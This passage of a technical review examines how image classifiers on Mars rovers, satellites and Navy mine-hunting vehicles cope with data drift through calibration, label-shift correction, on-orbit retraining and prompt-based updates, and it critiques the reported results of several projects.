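Instead of updating often, the team made the network answer less often. The Atlas shows a tag only if the network gives it a probability of at least 0.9. Leaving the other images untagged is called abstention, and it works only if the probabilities are honest. Neural networks tend to be overconfident, so the team calibrated MSLNet by temperature scaling, which divides all the raw scores by one number, T, before turning them into probabilities:

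p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_k is the raw score for class k. Suppose there are only two classes and their scores differ by 3. The higher-scoring class gets a probability of 0.95 with T = 1, so the Atlas shows the tag, but it gets 0.88 with T = 1.5, so the Atlas doesn't show it. Changing T never changes the order of the classes, so accuracy over all images stays at 74.5%. The published percentages for the 600 test images work out as follows.

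| Rule | Images answered | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer every image | 600 | 447 | 153 |
| Answer at 0.9 or above, uncalibrated | 383 | 334 | 49 |
| Answer at 0.9 or above, calibrated | 289 | 261 | 28 |

The calibrated network is right 90.3% of the time when it answers, but it gives no answer for 51.8% of the images. Calibration removed 21 wrong tags along with 73 right ones. Wagstaff and colleagues accepted this deliberately, and it may suit a search site, because a scientist looking for wheels would rather have a short reliable list than a long unreliable one. It would not suit a detector that has to catch every target.

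Abstention is an imperfect substitute for updating because its calibration can also go out of date. The team fitted T to the validation images, where confident answers were right 96.5% of the time, compared with 90.3% on the test images. That drop is about 2.7 standard errors, which is better evidence of change than the drop in overall accuracy, although fitting T to the validation images somewhat inflated the accuracy there. Before calibration, confident answers were right 89.8% of the time on the validation images and 87.2% on the test images, a difference that chance could easily explain.

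Coverage can also shrink without anyone noticing. When the team ran MSLNet over an archive of 1,057,912 Curiosity images, the network tagged 136,967 of them (13%) with a confidence of 0.9 or above, compared with 48% in the test. The test was a poor guide to coverage because the team had drawn its labelled samples from a pool of 126,133 images, and most of the archive lay outside that pool.

### Correcting for new class frequencies

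Wagstaff and colleagues suspected label shift, a change in how common each class is, and planned to correct for it. The class frequencies did differ between the validation and test sets. In the counts published in *MSL Curiosity Rover Images with Science and Engineering Classes* (Lu and Wagstaff, 2020), light-toned veins, mineral seams of interest to researchers studying past water, make up 4 of the 300 validation images and 27 of the 600 test images. Layered rock fell from 7% to under 3%. Across all 19 classes, about 16% of the total share shifted from some classes to others, though random sampling alone would produce a figure of 9% or 10% in sets this small. It is doubtful that this shift explains the lower accuracy, because the class that grew most, "nearby surface", is one of those the network handles best.

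Correcting for label shift needs no new labels. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, start from the fact that if each class looks the same as before, the network will make the same kinds of mistake at the same rates. Say a classifier sorts images into layered rock (A) and everything else (B). On old labelled images it marks 90% of the A images as A, and wrongly marks 20% of the B images as A. On a new stretch of ground, where nobody has labelled anything, it marks 34% of the images as A. If a is the true share of A, then

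0.9a + 0.2(1 − a) = 0.34

which gives 0.7a = 0.14, so a = 0.20. The true share of layered rock is 20%, well below the 34% that a simple count suggests. With more classes, the two error rates become a table showing how often the network gives each answer for each true class, and the single equation becomes a set of equations, one per class.

The developer can then use the new shares to correct individual answers. If p_i is the share of class i in the training data and q_i its share now, the developer multiplies the network's probability for class i by q_i / p_i and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose A made up half of the training images and makes up a fifth of the images now. Its factor is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, and the factor for B is 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6. If the network gives an image a probability of 0.70 for A and 0.30 for B, the multiplied values are 0.28 and 0.48, which rescale to 0.37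 and 0.63. The answer changes from A to B without any retraining.

Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, estimate the new shares differently. They start with the training shares, correct every prediction, average the corrected predictions to get a new estimate of the shares, and repeat until the estimate stops changing. They proved that this procedure can't get stuck at a local optimum, but it depends on good calibration. They tested it on a network that grades eye disease, whose original data were 73% healthy, using a set that was 50% healthy. Accuracy rose by 2.2 to 2.7 points when the predictions were calibrated with temperature scaling, the method MSLNet uses, and by 3.8 to 4.7 points with a version that adds a separate adjustment for each class. They simulated the shift by resampling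 the same images, so the appearance of each class did not change.

The most immediate of several obstacles to using the method on Mars is a shortage of labelled images. MSLNet's table of errors would have 361 cells, and the team had 300 validation images to fill it. Eleven of the 19 classes have five or fewer images. Light-toned veins have four, so one more miss would lower the estimated detection rate for that class by 25 percentage points.

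The method also works poorly when the network barely distinguishes two classes. If it marked 50% of A and 40% of B as A, the developer would have to divide by 0.1 instead of 0.7, and a sampling error of 2 points in the count would become an error of 20 points in the estimate. If it marked the same percentage of both as A, the equation would have no unique solution. The method cannot handle a class missing from the training data, because there are no error rates for it.

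The correction fails most dangerously when a class changes its appearance, because the result still looks believable. Suppose dust hides the layers and the classifier now marks only 50% of A images as A, while the true share of A is still 20%. It will mark 0.5 × 20% + 0.2 × 80% = 26% of images as A, and the equation will give a share of 8.6%. The developer would then scale down every score for layered rock, even though the network was already missing half of it. Lipton and colleagues suggest checking for this by reweighting the old images to the estimated shares and comparing them with the new ones. If the two sets still differ by more than sampling error allows, something besides the class frequencies has changed.

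HiRISENet, the orbital network, missed almost all the "spiders" in its test set. Spiders are pits with radiating troughs near the Martian south pole, which scientists think form when jets of carbon dioxide gas break through seasonal ice. Those in the test set looked so unlike those in the validation set that human labellers had trouble recognising them as the same thing, and the network found about one of the 42. This is covariate shift, and adjusting class frequencies cannot help when the network barely responds to the class. The team had split the images by source picture and not by date, so the cause is a difference between places or conditions, and not necessarily the passing of time. The problem did not show in HiRISENet's accuracy, which was 96.7% on the images it classified. To fix it, Wagstaff and colleagues propose more work on the spider images in the data set.

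### When the categories change

Users prompted some of the biggest changes to MSLNet. Version 1 had 24 classes, mostly parts of the rover, because the rover's planners had asked for them and labels already existed. The wheel class mattered most, because engineers had realised by 2017 that rough ground was wearing the wheels out faster than expected. Scientists then asked for more classes, and version 2 added them, including layered rock, light-toned veins and float rock (loose pieces on the surface).

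This is concept shift, because the correct label for a picture of layered bedrock changed from "ground" in version 1 to "layered rock" in version 2. Version 2 also merged many of the rover's parts into a single class, "other rover part". Merging classes takes much less work than splitting them, because a program can merge them by rewriting the old labels, but someone has to look at the pictures again to split "ground" into kinds of rock.

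The team avoided much of the relabelling by keeping both networks. Version 2 classifies every image first, and any image it labels "other rover part" goes to version 1 for a more specific label. Together they cover 35 classes. This preserves what version 1 learned about hardware, but if version 2 mistakes a scoop for a rock, the image never reaches version 1, which could have identified it.

Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026) prove in *Continual Visual Learning under Evolving Semantic Concept Shift* that unlabelled images cannot reveal a pure concept shift. A test that uses only the images has the same chance of a given result under the old labelling rule as under the new one, so it does no better than a coin toss at telling which rule applies. They conclude that an update needs a written statement of the new definitions and a few images labelled under them. The statement describes what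 has changed, and the images show where the new boundary falls. For example, a written definition can explain what "layered rock" means, but labelled images are needed to settle how faint the layers may be.

The method freezes a large pretrained network and trains a small add-on, which it applies strongly to images whose label has probably changed and weakly to the rest. Its score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on images whose correct label changed and its accuracy on images whose label did not, so an imbalance between the two lowers the score. A model that gets 90% on the changed images and 50% on the others scores 64%, below the ordinary average of 70%. In experiments, the method balanced the two accuracies better than ordinary fine-tuning or giving the model new descriptions. For MSLNet, the equivalent would be to test rock types and wheels separately after each revision, so that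 a gain on one could not hide a loss on the other. The benchmark is easier than the Mars problem in one respect, because each of its images has a detailed permanent annotation, such as a bird's species, that determines both the old and new labels. Curiosity's "ground" images had no such annotation.

### Later Mars classifiers

The team's next network, MERNet, classifies images from the older rovers Spirit and Opportunity. In *Content-Based Classification of Mars Exploration Rover Pancam Images* (2021), Lu, Zhao and colleagues labelled 3,004 images, a random fifth of the high-resolution pictures from each site the rovers had investigated. Both rovers had stopped working by then, so the sample could cover every site they would ever investigate, which isn't possible while a mission is still under way. MERNet can also give an image several labels, which removes MSLNet's awkward rule that volunteers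 had to pick one class even if a picture showed both a wheel and the horizon.

MERNet keeps the calibration and the 0.9 threshold, which affect some classes much more than others. For common classes such as soil and sky, the network still finds most of the images. For spherules, small round grains that appear in 29% of the labelled pictures, calibration cut the share it finds from 25% to 12%. For ten of the 25 classes, nearly all of them rare, the network produced no correct tag above the threshold, with or without calibration. A user who searches for one of these classes finds no pictures of it and could easily conclude that the archive has none. The paper reports no correction for label shift.

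Purohit and colleagues merged the labels from both versions of MSLNet into one set of 36 classes. They kept the split by sol for the newer images but split the older ones anew, so a score on the merged set does not measure drift over time. They also gave two general-purpose models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o Mini, written definitions of the classes and 500 of the images to classify. When the categories change, such a model can be given new definitions instead of being retrained. In May 2025, the two models classified 43% and 42% of the images correctly. Their makers have since replaced both, so the scores are weak evidence of how well current models would do.

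## Satellites that receive new models in orbit

Curiosity's classifier runs on Earth, where its developers can replace it over a network connection. Some satellites run their vision model on board, so every update has to be sent by radio while a ground station is in view. Operators accept this because the link is too slow to send every image down. Mateo-Garcia, Veitch-Michaelis and colleagues write that a detailed flood map can take up to 48 hours to reach rescuers, because people first have to download, process and interpret the images (*In-orbit demonstration of a re-trainable machine learning payload for processing optical imagery*, 2023). A satellite that finds the water itself can send a file of outlines, which in their tests was 400 to 800 times smaller than the image.

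Covariate shift usually affects a model from its first day in orbit. Before launch, the new camera has taken no pictures from space, so developers train the model on images from other satellites, most often the European Space Agency's Sentinel-2. The new camera's images differ from these in sharpness, colour and noise, and changes of season and wear add further differences. Engineers on four missions have chosen different ways to update the model, and the method determines what must be sent over the radio link.

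| Mission | Sent down for training | Sent up | Place of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorldFloods | Four images | New weights | Earth |
| ION SCV004 | Nothing | Nothing, because the labelled images were already on board | Satellite |
| SpIRIT | Model scores, times, positions and a few thumbnails | Ten labels | Satellite |
| Persistence | Images and model outputs | Patches for the weights that changed | Earth |

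### New weights from the ground

WorldFloods, a program that marks each pixel of an image as land, water or cloud, went into orbit in June 2021 on a satellite built by D-Orbit. Mateo-Garcia and colleagues had trained its networks on Sentinel-2 images, which show details of about 10 metres in up to 13 bands of light, including infrared. The satellite's own camera was uncalibrated and similar to a webcam. It recorded only red, green and blue, and its pixels were about a kilometre wide.

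A three-colour version of the model produced mostly random noise on this camera's images. The team first tried matching the colour distribution of the new images to that of the old ones, and retraining the model on Sentinel-2 images shrunk to a coarser resolution, neither of which needs new labels. Neither worked well enough, so they had four images sent down and outlined the land, water and cloud by hand.

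The training set had only four images, but every pixel was labeled, and the team cut the images into 5,048 overlapping tiles. They trained the model on three images, tested it on the fourth, and repeated this until each image had served as the test. Accuracy rose from very low to about the level that the earlier models had reached on Sentinel-2. Training from random starting weights worked about as well as fine-tuning, which suggests that the Sentinel-2 training had taught the network little that was useful for this camera.

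The team chose a network based on upload limits. Each packet sent to the satellite had to be smaller than 500 KB, and the two larger networks took up 8.3 MB and 15 MB even at two bytes per weight. A simple five-layer network with 260,000 weights took up about 540 KB and was nearly as accurate. The team uploaded its new weights, left the rest of the software unchanged to avoid introducing bugs, and ran the model on board. The model mapped water well in an unseen image, but it wrongly marked some areas as water in a corner darkened by the lens.

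This is convincing evidence that the update helped, because the old model's output was useless. But the update was a single repair of a mismatch that existed at launch, and the team didn't follow the new model through a change of season. The repair also depended on a fairly high-capacity downlink, since each of the four images would fill about 15 MB uncompressed.

### Training a small classifier on board

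A satellite that trains its own model doesn't need new weights from Earth. In *Fast Model Inference and Training On-Board of Satellites*, Růžička, Mateo-García and colleagues (2023) describe training part of a model on ION SCV004, a later D-Orbit satellite, which they believe was the first time a model was trained in orbit. A frozen network called RaVAEn, which they had trained on Earth, turned each four-band tile of 32 by 32 pixels into 128 numbers. On board they trained only a one-layer classifier, with 128 weights and one constant, to tell from those numbers whether the tile contained cloud.

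The training set had 1,305 tiles. One pass through it took 0.091 seconds, so a hundred passes would take about nine seconds. On the remaining tiles, the classifier reached a precision of 0.967, found 94.6% of the cloudy tiles and had an F1 score of 0.956.

The team prepared the tiles and labels on Earth from Sentinel-2 data. The experiment didn't use the satellite's own camera, so it doesn't show that a model can adapt to new conditions in orbit. Růžička and colleagues call the cloud task a demo and say they were mainly interested in the timing. Their result shows that computing power is no obstacle to an update this small, but a satellite would still need labels for its own images. They suggest that it could observe places whose state is already known, carry samples with known labels, or receive labels from another satellite with better instruments.

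The classifier's 129 numbers take up only 516 bytes at four bytes each, so uploading them from Earth would have been easy. On-board training helps more when the training images are too large to send down.

Du, Del Prete and colleagues scaled up the same design in *First On-Orbit Demonstration of a Geospatial Foundation Model* (2025). A geospatial foundation model is a large network trained on satellite images in general. Developers adapt it to each task by adding a small "head". The team shrank one such model, Prithvi, from 1.2 GB to 73 MB by training a smaller network to imitate it. They then tested the smaller network on images from Kanyini, an Australian satellite whose 75-metre pixels are much coarser than Sentinel-2's.

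The model's accuracy at detecting clouds fell by about half, to 39.8%. After the team retrained only the head on labelled Kanyini images, accuracy reached 97.2% on 792 test tiles. Flood detection did slightly better on Kanyini images than on the original data even before any retraining. The loss at launch therefore depends on the task as well as the camera, and an operator needs some labelled images from the new satellite to tell whether an update is needed.

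Faults on Kanyini and in the camera of a second payload, on the International Space Station, prevented the team from testing the model on live images. They instead sent prepared scenes to the station's computer and ran the model there, while the retraining took place on Earth.

### What SpIRIT's radio link could carry

SpIRIT, a satellite about the size of a large shoebox operated by the University of Melbourne, tested a model update that used the satellite's own images without sending most of them to the ground. *Flight Demonstration of On-Orbit Model Adaptation on the SpIRIT Nanosatellite* (Joukhadar, Ortiz del Castillo and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as a cloud detector with about 2.5 million weights. The team had trained it on 76,800 Sentinel-2 tiles, of which 76% were cloudy, meaning that clouds covered at least a fifth of the tile.

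The link carried about 1 MB a day down and 100 KB a day up, and SpIRIT's other instruments shared it. The times below are for a model using the whole link.

| Item | Direction | Size | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One full image | Down | 6–7 MB | 6–7 days |
| All 128 images used in the study | Down | 770–900 MB | More than two years |
| One thumbnail | Down | 500 KB | Half a day |
| All the weights, at four bytes each | Up | 10 MB | 100 days |
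| All the weights, at two bytes each | Up | 5 MB | 50 days |
| The last layer's weights | Up | About 4 KB | About an hour |
| Ten labels | Up | Less than 1 KB | Minutes |

A model that took 100 days to arrive would reflect conditions from the previous season, even if labelling and training were instant. Joukhadar and colleagues concluded that the usual loop of downloading images, retraining and uploading weights was impractical, so they sent up labels and trained the model on the satellite.

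Their conclusion is right for the whole network, but they retrained only the last layer. In the standard version of this network, MobileNetV3Small, that layer takes in 1,024 features per image and has about a thousand weights for a yes-or-no answer. The features of all 128 images would fill about 520 KB, or half a day's downlink. If the on-board software could export them, the team could train the last layer on Earth and send up 4 KB of weights. This would take a little more radio time than sending labels, but the team could test the layer on held-out images before the satellite used it.

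### Weather data as labels

SpIRIT's team called their method Telemetry-First In-orbit Fine-Tuning, which had five stages. In the first, the satellite took pictures and ran the original model on them. The team kept 128 images for which the satellite had pointed its camera correctly, covering latitudes from 80° south to 80° north. The computer could process only 20 images at a time, so this stage took seven runs over several weeks. For each image, the satellite sent down the model's raw score, the time and the position of the image's centre.

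In the second stage, the team used the time and position to look up cloud cover in ERA5, a global record that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts builds by combining observations with a weather model. For each image, they averaged the cloud cover at 36 points on a grid measuring two degrees of latitude by two degrees of longitude, about 220 km from north to south. They labelled the image cloudy if the average was above 20%, to match the rule used before launch.

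A weak label like this is unreliable under patchy cloud, because the camera may have caught a gap. The team therefore calculated the standard deviation of the 36 readings. If it was below 20 percentage points, they accepted the weather label. Otherwise the satellite sent down a thumbnail and a person decided. One overcast scene had an average of 99.75% and a deviation of 0.76, so the team kept the weather label. Another had an average of 42.67% and a deviation of 35.39, so it went to a person.

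Of the 128 labels, 101 came from weather data and 27 from people. Downlinking the thumbnails for those 27 images would have taken about two weeks. In total, 95 images were cloudy and 33 were clear.

The check for patchy skies doesn't catch every doubtful label. An even layer of thin cloud has a low deviation, so its label depends on which side of 20% the average falls. One image in the final test had an average of 19.8%. The method is also harder to apply to small targets. Joukhadar and colleagues think it could work for ship detection if another source replaced the weather data, but a position error that hardly matters for a cloud bank could put the wrong label on a picture of a ship.

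During this stage the team also recalibrated the original model. They used Platt scaling, which resembles the temperature scaling of Curiosity's classifier but shifts the raw scores as well as dividing them:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ℓ − B) / T))

Here ℓ is the raw score, and T and B are numbers fitted to labelled images. With a new threshold of 0.685, the share of cloudy images that the model found rose from 18.5% to 47.7%. Its AUROC stayed at 0.555 because calibration doesn't change the order of the scores. Guessing would give 0.5, so the original model could barely tell cloud from clear sky in SpIRIT's images.

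These percentages don't match the 128 images they are supposed to describe. They match exactly if the team scored 98 images, 65 cloudy and 33 clear, which would mean 30 cloudy images are missing from the calculation.

### Why the ten training images were all clear

In the third stage the team picked images for training. Operations limited each training run to ten, so they wanted the ones from which the model could learn most. They ranked all 128 by the gap between the model's calibrated probability and the weather's cloud cover,

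δ = |p − w|

where w is the average cover as a fraction. The ten images with the largest gaps were all clear, and the model had called all ten cloudy.

The ranking rule made this outcome almost inevitable because the calibrated model gave nearly every image about the same probability. In the later test, 17 of 20 probabilities lay within 0.02 of the threshold, and those of the ten chosen images ranged only from 0.685 to 0.719. If p is about 0.7 for every image, a cloudless image has a gap of 0.7 and a fully overcast one has a gap of 0.3, so the rule ranks the clearest images first.

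On the 98 images, the calibrated model missed 34 cloudy scenes and raised eight false alarms, yet the training set contained no example of a missed cloud. Eight false alarms is inconsistent with the ten among the chosen images, so the team must have used a different threshold or set of images for one of the counts. Choosing the five cloudy and five clear images with the largest gaps would have avoided the imbalance within the same limit of ten.

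In the fourth stage, the team sent up the ten labels, and SpIRIT used them to retrain the last layer of its model on images that never left the satellite. It made five passes through the images, one image at a time.

### Testing SpIRIT's result

The last stage compared the old and new models on the same images, none of which were among the ten used for training. This design is sound because a difference in scores can't come from a difference in scenes. The team planned to run the new model on the other 118 images in six runs, but only results from the first run, of 20 images, reached Earth before faults ended the mission.

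| Model | Found, of 17 cloudy images | Found, of 3 clear images | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.284 |
| Original, calibrated | 7 | 1 | 0.538 | 0.284 |
| Updated in orbit | 17 | 2 | 0.971 | 0.794 |
| Always answering "cloudy" | 17 | 0 | 0.919 | 0.500 |

The rise in F1 from 0.100 to 0.971 looks enormous, but the last row, which Joukhadar and colleagues don't report, shows how little it takes. Since 17 of the 20 images were cloudy, a program that answers "cloudy" every time has a precision of 0.85 and finds every cloudy image, which gives

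F1 = 2 × 0.85 × 1 / (0.85 + 1) = 0.919

The updated model beat this by recognising two clear images. The team also varied the model's threshold from 0.01 to 0.99, and F1 stayed above 0.90 for thresholds up to 0.97. This is only weakly reassuring, because F1 can't fall below 0.919 even if the threshold is lowered until the model calls every image cloudy.

The updated model probably learned something about clouds. It called exactly two of the 20 images clear, and both were clear according to the labels. If it had picked two images at random, the chance that both came from the three clear ones would be 3 in 190, or 1.6%.

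It is hard to say how much the model learned, because its AUC of 0.794 comes from only three clear images and 17 cloudy ones. AUC is the share of the 51 clear-cloudy pairs in which the cloudy image scores higher, with ties counted as half. The two clear images that the model recognised scored below all 17 cloudy ones, which accounts for 34 pairs. The third received a cloud probability of 1.000 and added only 6.5, for a total of 40.5 out of 51.

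The team estimated the uncertainty by drawing new sets of 20 from the same images thousands of times. The middle 95% of the AUC values ran from 0.412 to 1.000. That range includes 0.5, so on this measure the model might be no better than guessing. The range is wide mostly because of the one bad image. About 30% of the time, a redrawn set leaves it out and the AUC is perfect. About 4% of the time, the set contains three copies of it and the AUC is roughly 0.38.

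The gain may also look larger than it was because the original model scored lower on these 20 images (0.284) than on the larger set (0.555). Measured from 0.555, the improvement would be about 0.24 instead of 0.51.

The labels also limit the test. Weather data supplied 16 of the 20 labels, so the scores partly measure agreement with a weather record. The updated model's only error was on the image with the least cloud, an average cover of 0.4%. Either the model mistook something else for cloud, or the record missed some cloud. A thumbnail of that image would have used half a day's downlink and helped to show which explanation was right.

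The direction of the change is harder to account for. The satellite trained only on clear images, and yet the updated model called 18 of the 20 test images cloudy, compared with 3 before the update. For an image labelled clear, the training loss is −log(1 − p), and its slope with respect to the raw score is p, which is always positive. Every step therefore lowers the raw score of the training image x. With ordinary gradient descent, the score of any other image x′ changes in proportion to

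−p · (f(x) · f(x′) + 1)

where f(x) is the list of features that the frozen layers produce. The score of a cloudy image can rise only if its features point in roughly the opposite direction from those of the clear images. AdamW, the training method on SpIRIT, changes the size of the steps but should not reverse their general direction.

Yet one cloudy image went from a probability of 0.456 to 1.000. The features of cloudy and clear images may really be opposed in this way. Or the supposedly frozen layers may have changed. Networks of this type keep running averages of the data that pass through them, and those averages keep changing during training, even with frozen weights, unless the programmer turns this off. A reversed label, with "clear" stored as "cloudy", would explain the general rise but not why one clear image fell from 0.552 to 0.324. Joukhadar and colleagues don't discuss the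 question. Training the same network on Earth with ten clear images and the same settings would be an easy way to investigate it.

SpIRIT showed that a small satellite can retrain a layer of its model on its own images, using labels that fit into a fraction of a day's uplink. It is uncertain whether this update improved the cloud detector. One round of training also can't show whether repeated updates would keep the model accurate or make it forget what it had learned before.

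### Patches and a year-long comparison on Persistence

*Advancing AI Reliability for Space Missions through Machine Learning Operations* (Bonham-Carter, Pascual and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Canadian company Mission Control plans to test repeated updates in Mission Persistence. A satellite about the size of SpIRIT, built by Spire Global, photographs the ground and sorts each image tile into one of 11 classes, such as water, urban land, cloud or snow. It sends images and model outputs to Earth, where engineers label new images, retrain the model and send back an update. A second network can suggest the labels, but people review them before training.

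To save uplink, the engineers send a patch, a file that contains only the parts of the weights that have changed. The patch is tiny if they retrain only the last layer. Fine-tuning every layer usually changes almost every weight a little, which makes the patch nearly as large as the model.

Before sending an update to the satellite, the engineers check that the training images resemble the satellite's own in resolution, altitude and viewing angle, and include every class. The new model must reach 70% accuracy. They also test it on a small set of images from another satellite with the same type of camera, and run it on a copy of the flight computer. An update may need separate legal approval.

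The 70% threshold is loose. The team's pre-launch model scored 86.9% on Sentinel-2 images, so an update could score 15 points lower and still pass. The threshold would catch a failure as bad as the mistaken updates in Jeon and colleagues' wildlife-camera study, which scored about 65%, but miss somewhat milder ones. Scoring the new model and the one in orbit on the same recent images, as SpIRIT's team did after their update, would catch both. On Persistence, the engineers could do this before uploading anything.

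The team also simulated a long mission on the ground. They divided a Sentinel-2 data set into four blocks by season, trained a model on the first, and tested it on each later block before adding that block to the training set. Accuracy on the next block fell at first and rose later. Bonham-Carter and colleagues point out that the blocks don't follow one another in time as real images would, and that by the third block the model had seen three quarters of the training data. As in the harbour trial, the test doesn't separate the benefit of newer data from that of more data.

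The main experiment compares static models with models that engineers keep updating over a year in orbit. The other missions lack such a comparison, but its meaning depends on when the static model is frozen. In the abstract, the model stays in its pre-launch state, while in the conclusion, engineers freeze it after the commissioning phase, the first weeks of checks in orbit. A model frozen before launch has never seen the satellite's own images, so a model updated even once might beat it by a wide margin, as happened with WorldFloods. That gap would show the value of adapting once to a new camera. A model frozen after commissioning could already be adapted to the camera, in which case the remaining gap would measure drift during the mission. Testing against both static models would separate the two effects.

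Mission Control's *Canada's Giant Leap for AI in Space* confirms that the satellite was launched in June 2025 but gives no results from the comparison. Until results are published, Persistence is evidence that engineers consider regular updates feasible, but not of how much accuracy those updates add.

### New text in place of new weights

On 16 April 2026 the satellite YAM-9 ran a model that operators can redirect without changing its weights. *NAVI-Orbital* (2026) describes the software, which came from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and the company Loft Orbital. It uses Gemma 3, a vision-language model from Google DeepMind that takes in images and text together and replies in text. NAVI-Orbital sorts each scene into a category, describes it in writing and answers the operator's follow-up questions.

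According to NAVI-Orbital's developers, making a satellite look for something new usually meant writing commands, rechecking the on-board software and uploading new program files. With NAVI-Orbital, an operator instead edits a written request, called a prompt, and uploads it. A 500-character prompt would take about seven minutes to upload over SpIRIT's link, compared with 100 days for SpIRIT's cloud detector.

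Prompts suit concept shift especially well because a new definition can go straight into the prompt, as with the general-purpose models tried on Curiosity's images. They are less useful for covariate shift. If a camera's images are too blurred or oddly coloured for the model to recognise a bridge, a better description of bridges may not help.

The team did not fine-tune Gemma 3 for YAM-9's camera and gave it uncorrected images, so the model had to rely on its broad original training. There is little evidence of how well this works. The system correctly classified 88.16% of 7,960 benchmark images on the ground, but those images did not come from YAM-9. ScienceAlert's *In a First for Science, This AI Satellite Can Identify What It Sees From Space* (2026) reports that the satellite had made only two live captures by the time of the article. The developers had not tested how the system responds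 to hostile prompts, and they describe their work as a feasibility result.

*Post-Launch Capability Expansion of Vision-Language Models via Prompting for On-Orbit Spacecraft Inspection* (2026) applies prompting to satellites that inspect other spacecraft. Whatever a satellite observes, its operator still needs labelled images from that satellite's camera to test which requests the model can handle, and has to repeat the test as conditions change.

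If a test shows that the model itself has to change, its size becomes a problem. The smallest Gemma 3 model that accepts images has about four billion weights. Even compressed to half a byte each, they would take 55 years to send over a link like SpIRIT's. For a small satellite with such a link, operators have to load the large model before launch and leave it unchanged. They could later train only a small added part, such as the heads that Du and colleagues retrained.

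## Military target recognition: mine-hunting underwater vehicles and drones

Crews can reach the US Navy's mine-hunting underwater vehicles when they surface, yet getting a new recognition model on board used to take about six months. *Mean time to effect* (2026), a blog post by Domino Data Lab, which supplies the Navy's updating software, explains that the Navy tied new software to the hardware's maintenance schedule. Project AMMO (Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations) aimed to separate software updates from that schedule.

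The vehicles carry cameras and side-scan sonar, which sends sound pulses to both sides and turns the echoes into a picture of the seabed. An object on the bottom appears as a bright patch with a shadow behind it. An automatic target recognition (ATR) model marks the objects that might be mines, and sailors review the images.

### How seabeds and mines change

Alex Campbell of the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the armed forces, told Bloomberg in 2024 that "the bottom of the ocean in the Red Sea looks different" from the bottom off Hawaii. This is covariate shift, because the images change but a mine is still a mine. A mine's appearance also changes as marine life grows on it and currents shift the sand around it, according to *Terrain characterisation for online adaptability of automated sonar processing* (2024), by Guerneve, Loizou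 and colleagues, most of whom work at SeeByte, an Edinburgh company that makes software for underwater vehicles. The paper reports that automatic target recognition (ATR) gets worse quickly on cluttered seabeds, where the background both hides real objects and sets off false alarms.

Mines differ by region too. A model that only separates "mine-like" from "other" may still catch an unfamiliar type if its shape resembles a known one, but nobody can tell how often without images of the new type.

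The U.S. Navy described the problem in an early 2023 call for research proposals, *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) in Complex Underwater Environments*. Its existing models worked on seabeds that were even and had little marine life, but elsewhere they confused marine life with targets. The Navy wanted a model that could learn in the field from operators' decisions without losing its earlier performance. Officials said the sensors would probably change, but that they did not expect a model to handle data sets it had not trained on. If so, every new sensor or region requires retraining, and the vehicles use an unsuitable model until the retraining is done.

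### Project AMMO from 2022 to 2026

DIU asked companies for proposals on 31 May 2022, according to Fiddler AI, one of the winners. It received about 30. ExecutiveBiz reports that DIU signed agreements that autumn with five companies: Arize AI, Domino Data Lab, Fiddler AI, Latent AI and Weights & Biases. The contracts had a ceiling of $7.5 million. Domino's platform connected the parts, and Latent AI's software adapted the models to run on the vehicles.

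Fiddler AI supplied the drift monitor, which tracks how image features change over time. It needs no labels, so it can run on every mission. But the images can change without the model performing worse, and a similar trigger did not help decide when to update the wildlife-camera models.

The main test took place in autumn 2023 at a naval exercise called an Integrated Battle Problem. Commander Eli Ford, who helped manage the programme, describes the test in Domino Data Lab's *U.S. Navy makes mine detection intelligence more trustworthy with Domino*. The team collected sensor data, trained new models on a wider range of threats and sent them back to the operators. Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* reports that the time needed for an update fell by 97%, from six months to a few days. Part of the saving came from sending the model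 to a vehicle remotely when it surfaced, instead of taking the vehicle out of the water.

The Navy then bought the system. In April 2025 Domino won $16.5 million from a Pentagon fund for fielding new technology quickly, and Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* reports that the work was widening beyond mines. A year later, Domino won a contract that the press valued at up to $99.7 million. The Department of War's *Contracts for April 22, 2026* (2026) gives a firm price of $16.6 million for one year. The total reaches $99.7 million only if the Navy exercises all four one-year options, which would run to April 2031. The notice describes software for systems throughout the department and does not mention mines or AMMO.

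The Reuters article *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino* (Stone, 2026) linked the contract to the clearing of Iranian mines from the Strait of Hormuz. Thomas Robinson, Domino's chief operating officer, gave Stone a hypothetical example in which the Navy could have vehicles trained on Russian mines in the Baltic ready for Iranian ones "in a week rather than a year". The Navy had no immediate comment.

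The published update times differ. Verdict (2024) reports DIU's figure, and Domino Data Lab (2024) gives the company's own figure from the same day, which it later revised.

| Who gave the figure | What it covers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIU, June 2024 | Updating a model | 6 months | A few days |
| Major Nick Ksiazek of DIU, 2024 | Deploying a model | 6 months | Less than a week |
| Domino, June 2024 | Deploying a model | 6 months | 2 weeks |
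| Domino, June 2024 | Retraining a model | 12 months | 2 weeks |
| Domino, August 2026 | Deploying a model | 6 months | 6 days |
| Domino, August 2026 | Retraining a model | 12 months | 6 days |

A 97% cut from six months leaves five or six days, which fits DIU's figure and Domino's later one. Two weeks would be a 92% cut. The larger disagreement is over how long the old process took. If retraining and deployment happened one after the other, the old process took 18 months and the new one takes 12 days. If DIU's six months covered both, the old process took a third of those 18 months. It is unclear when the timing starts for any of the figures, so they may leave out the time spent collecting and labelling sonar images, which was the slowest step for the Mars and wildlife models.

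### No published accuracy, before or after

The announcements, contract notices and press reports about AMMO contain no detection or false-alarm rates from before or after the project. The public evidence shows that the Navy can replace a model faster, but not that the replacement recognises mines better.

The closest thing to a result is Campbell's statement that AI had halved the time needed to search the seabed, shortened missions by two days and freed ten sailors per mission. Better recognition could produce those savings, but so could a model that marks fewer objects, because sailors would have less to review even if the model missed more mines.

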